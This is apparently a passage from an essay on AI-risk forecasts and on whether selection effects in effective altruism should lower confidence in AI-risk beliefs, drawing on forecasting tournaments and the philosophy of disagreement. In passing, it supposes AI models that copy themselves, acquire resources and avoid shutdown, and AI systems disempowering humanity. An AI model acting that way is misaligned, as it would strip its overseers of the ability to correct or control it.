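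The scores are little help in judging who is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Those most and least worried about AI had also made similar short-term forecasts, so events by 2025 could provide little evidence about which group was right.

Still, the superforecasters' mistake about the speed of progress matters if they thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected AI to develop slowly. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate substantially but leave it far below the experts'.

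The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, shows that superforecasters have since largely caught up with experts in their expectations for the technology itself. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as an 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. When asked when AGI would arrive if it comes this century, superforecasters gave a median of 2047 and experts 2050.

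The panel's latest estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 12% and its superforecasters at 2%, but those estimates were not conditional on the pace of progress. The panel recruited different experts, so the figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put its chance at 70%, and the experts put it at 62%.

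### Why so few people changed their minds

The superforecasters' low estimates are what one would expect if the case for AI risk mostly persuades people who are drawn to it. They read the arguments carefully, with money at stake, and most stayed at 1% or below. The median sceptic in the 2023 study had spent 80 hours on the case, so believers can't assume that doubters just haven't heard enough of it. A community where nearly everyone thinks catastrophe is quite likely is probably missing many people who would have heard the whole argument and still disagreed.

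But superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their reputation on questions where little usually changes. In the tournament, a simple rule that nothing would change did better than the typical participant, so a habit of expecting little change works well on most short-range questions, and would keep working until something unprecedented happened.

A good forecasting record is also weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 0.4% chance and another gives each of them 3%. If none of the disasters happens, the outcome favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, even though their estimates differ more than sevenfold. Superforecasters' records are good evidence that they reason well about ordinary politics, but much weaker evidence that 0.38% is a better estimate than 3%.

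Neither point explains why the experts and the concerned participants kept their risk estimates so far above the sceptics' after hearing the sceptics' objections. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people on both sides looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried others were, as effective altruists do with one another.

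Other results fit this explanation. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a general view of how fragile the world is, though it could also mean that they expect AI to make the other dangers worse. The two groups agreed almost exactly on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long record, so the experts weren't alarmed about everything. The groups disagreed where there was little data and they had to rely more on prior assumptions, as Cremer and Kemp would expect.

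These assumptions do seem to change in response to events. The superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact after watching it improve. The sceptics in the 2023 study said their estimate of the danger would rise about tenfold, to 1%, if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group found by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of such a finding at about 1%. The concerned participants would become less worried if there were no such finding. But the institute expected that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

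The studies also test Sempere's suspicion that the case for AI risk looks strong because few people have worked on the objections. In 2023, eleven able sceptics spent a great deal of time developing those objections and arguing them to people who believed the case. If the case looked strong only for that reason, many of the believers should have changed their minds. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

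## Whether a selected membership makes the belief less credible

Even if selection explains a good part of the agreement about AI, the cause of a belief can't make it false. Someone who expects rain because of a horoscope may still be right. Critics would like to go from "people like you tend to end up believing this" to "you should believe it less". That step appears in lists of logical fallacies as the genetic fallacy, which means attacking a belief by pointing to what caused it.

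The cause of a belief does affect how far we should trust it, though. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, a LessWrong essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't evaluate a position themselves trust its move because they know how the program searches for one. In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) points out that if you learn you were hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

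Selection doesn't automatically make a belief less credible. LSE's *The Origin of Belief* observes that every belief has some causal history. It quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint about the zealot who is never troubled "that mere accident has decided" which creed he holds. But if accident alone discredited a belief, it would discredit nearly all of them, including the belief that the earth is round, which most people learned from whoever happened to teach them.

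### One member's case

Consider Nina, an imaginary programmer who found LessWrong at 22, read the case for AI risk there and later joined effective altruism. If a friend had sent her to Giving What We Can instead, she might now donate to malaria charities and think AI a distraction. The argument against her belief has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nina worries about AI because she came through LessWrong.
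2. Coming through LessWrong has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.
3. If something with no bearing on the truth explains why a person holds a belief rather than a rival one, that person should be less confident in it.
4. So Nina should be less confident that AI is dangerous.

The 2019 EA Survey allows a rough estimate of how often premise 1 is true. If 20% of non-members made AI a top priority, the survey's odds ratio for LessWrong members implies that 38% of members would. If the site caused the whole difference and dissuaded nobody, then 18 of every 38 members who made AI a top priority, or 47%, wouldn't have done so without it. The true figure is probably lower, since the analysts thought their estimates were too high.

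"Because" in premise 1 is also ambiguous, since it can introduce a cause of a belief or a reason for it. Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory is both a cause of the belief and a reason for it. Nina could similarly say that she worries because nobody knows how to correct a system more capable than its makers. She came across that reason on LessWrong, but that doesn't make it a worse reason.

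### Oxford, Harvard and LessWrong

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that having reasons for a belief might not be enough to make it credible. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000, he recalls choosing Oxford over Harvard in 1961, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers relied on a distinction between analytic truths, which hold by the meanings of words alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. W. V. O. Quine, at Harvard, rejected the distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence.

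Cohen's reasoning supports premise 3. He argued that it isn't rational to prefer a belief to its rival if you know you lack good reason to, and that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival belief. People who reflect on the convictions they grew up with must often admit that they disagree with others because of their upbringing rather than because their grounds are better. Many ordinary religious and political convictions would then be irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. He exempted beliefs with overwhelming support, such as the belief that the earth is round, but the case for AI risk is nowhere near that strong.

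Nina might answer that she knows a deeper case for AI risk than the doubters know against it. Cohen considered this defence of his own belief and rejected it, because although Oxford may have offered a deeper case for the distinction, he could be pretty sure that Harvard offered an equally deep case against it.

Nina is better placed than Cohen in one way, because her grounds may be better than those of the doubters she meets. Most of them have spent little time on the subject, and if Sempere is right, nobody has put as many years into the case against AI risk as others have put into the case for it. But part of her advantage comes from more people having worked on her side. Cohen thought that an imaginary twin with the opposite upbringing should trouble a believer as much as a real one would. By the same reasoning, Nina should compare her grounds with the case that an equally large and able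 community of sceptics would have produced, and nobody knows how good that case would be.

### Is the real problem disagreement?

According to Vavova, White argues that discoveries like Cohen's should worry us only because they involve disagreement with other intelligent people. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view. If they are right, Nina can ignore how she found the argument for AI risk and should look at who rejects it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study are the obvious people to start with, since they spent weeks on the argument and still rejected it. They would give her the same reason for doubt if she had first met the argument in a university course.

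Vavova disagrees with White, arguing that if an evil dictator brainwashed everyone, people would have reason to distrust their beliefs even though nobody dissented. In the debate over AI risk, this matters most for assumptions that both sides share, such as that very capable AI will arrive this century. If the participants in the 2023 study got that expectation from the same few books and websites, their agreement is weaker support for it than it looks.

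### Evidence of error

Vavova would replace premise 3 with a narrower rule. You should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, where that reason is independent of the belief and the arguments for it. She illustrates the rule with an experiment in which everyone sees the same data on pet therapy for elderly patients, but a video has subliminally primed half of them to read the data in a particular way. The data convince you that pet therapy works, and then you learn about the priming but not which group you were in. You can't argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have been in the half that wasn't primed. There is a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should become less confident.

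White warned that if we need independent grounds for trusting our own reasoning, we will end up doubting everything, because nobody can supply such grounds for all their beliefs at once. Vavova's rule avoids this by letting Nina hold a view on AI risk without first proving that she is a reliable judge of it. She only has to respond when she gets specific evidence that she isn't.

The 47% is only the chance that LessWrong changed Nina's mind, although it resembles the 50% in the experiment. The priming made people misread data, whereas LessWrong may have helped Nina read it better. She needs to know whether the site's influence was bad, and she can't settle that by saying that LessWrong was right about AI risk.

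She does have some independent evidence on both sides. Members tend to overestimate one another's concern about AI, which is a reason for suspicion. Vavova also mentions a "guru effect", in which students fall under the influence of a charismatic teacher, and this is likely on a site that grew up around one forceful writer's essays. In the belief's favor, the community has a good record of forecasting AI progress, though that record has been reviewed selectively.

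If Nina concludes from this that LessWrong readers and other well-informed people judge AI risk about equally well, she is in the position that Vavova thinks Cohen was in. The link between where people studied and what they believe shows that somebody has made a mistake, and Nina has no independent reason to think the others made it. She should then become less confident, though Vavova's rule doesn't determine by how much.

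### A defence of keeping the belief

In *Permission to Believe*, Miriam Schoenfield (2014) argues that people in Nina's position can sometimes keep their confidence. She thinks the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion, because reasonable people weigh evidence by different standards. For example, palaeontologists can disagree about what killed the dinosaurs without being irrational. If LessWrong gave Nina one reasonable set of standards and another community would have given her a different reasonable set, she would have reasoned well either way, so learning about LessWrong's influence gives her no reason to think she reasoned badly.

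It does give Nina reason to think that she could easily have ended up with a false belief. Schoenfield replies that this is true of anyone who takes a side on such a question. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave and considers whether God exists, knowing that the evidence permits either answer. Although no community has influenced him, he too has no grounds for expecting his answer to be true if he sets aside the reasoning that led him to it. If Nina had to give up her belief for this reason, he would have to give up his, and nobody could take a side on any question where the evidence permits two answers.

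This defence works less well for most effective altruists than for someone with a religious upbringing. Schoenfield is more confident about beliefs formed in childhood, because they shape the rest of a person's thinking and so probably fit with it. A belief acquired as an adult may conflict with standards the person already had, and she thinks Cohen's belief might do so. Nina, who formed her belief at 22, could check for such a conflict by asking whether she would accept an equally long and speculative argument about nutrition or about where to invest her savings.

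The defence also has a drawback, because Schoenfield says that people can keep such beliefs only if they recognise the alternatives as equally rational. So Nina would have to grant that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may be reasoning as well as she is. A foundation deciding what to fund would then have no reason to use her estimate instead of that person's.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes gray cases, in which the discovery worries the believer and gives them a reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify a change of mind. Nina might be in a gray case, and could respond by spending a month reading the best sceptical writing she can find.

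### How far to adjust

Selecting people for openness to unusual ideas can make their acceptance of an argument weaker evidence that it is sound. Suppose an ordinary reader accepts 60% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, while a reader selected for openness accepts 80% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of the argument being sound is then 6 if the ordinary reader accepts it, but about 2.7 if the selected reader does.

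An ordinary reader and an open reader both start with a 10% probability that the case for AI risk is sound, or odds of 1 to 9. Both read the case and are convinced. The ordinary reader should move to odds of 6 to 9, or 40%, and the open reader to 2.7 to 9, or about 23%. The open reader's reaction is weaker evidence because of that openness, but it still more than doubles the probability.

Other traits would have other effects, as the table shows. The last two readers are also invented.

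| Reader | Accepts if sound | Accepts if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Probability after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Open to unusual ideas | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Good at spotting errors | 75% | 5% | 15 | 63% |
| Both open and good at spotting errors | 90% | 15% | 6 | 40% |

A group made up of the last kind of reader would contain one and a half times as many believers as a group of ordinary readers, whether or not the argument was sound. A critic would be right that selection had raised the level of belief, but each member's acceptance would be exactly as strong evidence that the argument was sound as an ordinary reader's.

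Openness in effective altruism probably falls between the second row and the fourth. Matthews says it helped people foresee AI progress, but the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong, presumably had it too. Researchers could place the trait more precisely by giving members and outsiders a set of unfamiliar arguments, half of them containing a planted mistake, and measuring how often each group accepted the bad ones.

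Nina's credence should be 23% if she is like the open reader and can judge the argument only by whether it convinces her. An outsider who meets only people who accepted the argument learns less than Nina does, because those who rejected it have left, whereas Nina knows that she might have rejected it.

Nina also can't simply add up her friends' opinions, because they may make the same mistakes she does. If a second open reader accepts the argument, the probability rises from 23% to 44% if that reader's mistakes are independent of hers, but stays at 23% if the reader falls for exactly the same bad arguments. An ordinary reader who accepted the argument and made independent mistakes would raise the probability to 64%, so a convinced outsider can be stronger evidence for Nina than another convinced member.

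Nina may have to correct her starting point too. If openness had also led her to start at 20% instead of 10%, she would end at 40%, the same as the ordinary reader, and no one could tell from her final opinion that her evidence was weaker.

The probability that an argument is sound is also different from the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if the argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. Before reading the argument, both readers should put the chance of catastrophe at 2.9%. After reading it, the ordinary reader should put it at 8.6% and the open reader at 5.3%. A forecaster would consider that difference large, but someone who thinks a 1% risk calls for much more safety research would recommend it at either figure.

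### Sceptics are selected too

Anyone who discounts believers for their background has to apply the same test to skeptics of the argument, who might also have believed something else in other company. A machine learning researcher may have colleagues who find talk of extinction embarrassing, and a job that would be less pleasant if the warnings were right. A superforecaster may have a good record partly because they expect little change.

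Suppose a habitually sceptical reader accepts 30% of sound arguments and only 3% of unsound ones. Starting from 10% again, the readers should react to rejecting the argument as follows:

- the sceptical reader should go down to 7.4%
- the ordinary reader should go down to 4.7%
- the open reader should go down to 3.1%

The sceptic's rejection is therefore the weakest evidence against the argument, because the sceptic rejects most sound arguments too. But if the sceptic accepted it, the probability would rise to 53%. A person's reaction is generally more informative when it goes against their usual tendency.

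So an observer should pay most attention to open-minded people who studied the case for AI risk and rejected it, and to habitual sceptics who came to accept it. Effective altruism has open-minded people who rejected the case, including some of the 22 doubters in the interviews. Stuart Russell may be an example of a sceptic who was persuaded, though an observer would also need to know how many similar people read the same arguments and didn't change their minds.

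The two sides' biases don't necessarily cancel out when the test is applied to both. If the open reader accepts the argument and the sceptic rejects it, and their errors are unrelated, the probability rises from 10% to 23%, then falls to about 18%. With other acceptance rates it could end below 10%. Believers and doubters may both hold their views only because of their friends, and that would still leave open which group is closer to the truth.

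### Why the arguments still have to be assessed

Cohen's second step depends on whether your grounds are better than the other side's, and facts about who went to which university can't settle that. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a philosophy blog post, argues that in his example, Cohen's belief is immediately undermined if the Harvard philosophers' reasons are just as weighty, considered impartially, and each side merely knows its own reasons better. Cohen would have to examine their reasons to find out whether they are just as weighty.

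The calculations above consider only whether a reader was convinced. This is reasonable for someone who can't follow the argument, as with Deep Blue's chess moves, but most people can examine at least some of the steps. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, for example, mainly doubted the step where AI systems disempower humanity. Who belongs to effective altruism has no bearing on how well armies, governments and companies could resist such systems. To make progress on that step, people would have to study those institutions and what AI systems can do.

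Selection matters most where bad arguments are hard to detect. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*, a comment on the EA Forum, argues that members of the movement don't appreciate how qualitative many of the arguments about AI and the long-term future are, or how dangerous that is when combined with selection. A reader's disposition has less influence when an argument can be checked by experiment or proof. If checking meant that every reader accepted only 2% of unsound arguments, an ordinary reader's acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 30 and an open reader's 40. The open reader would then be the better guide, because she would still accept more of the sound arguments.
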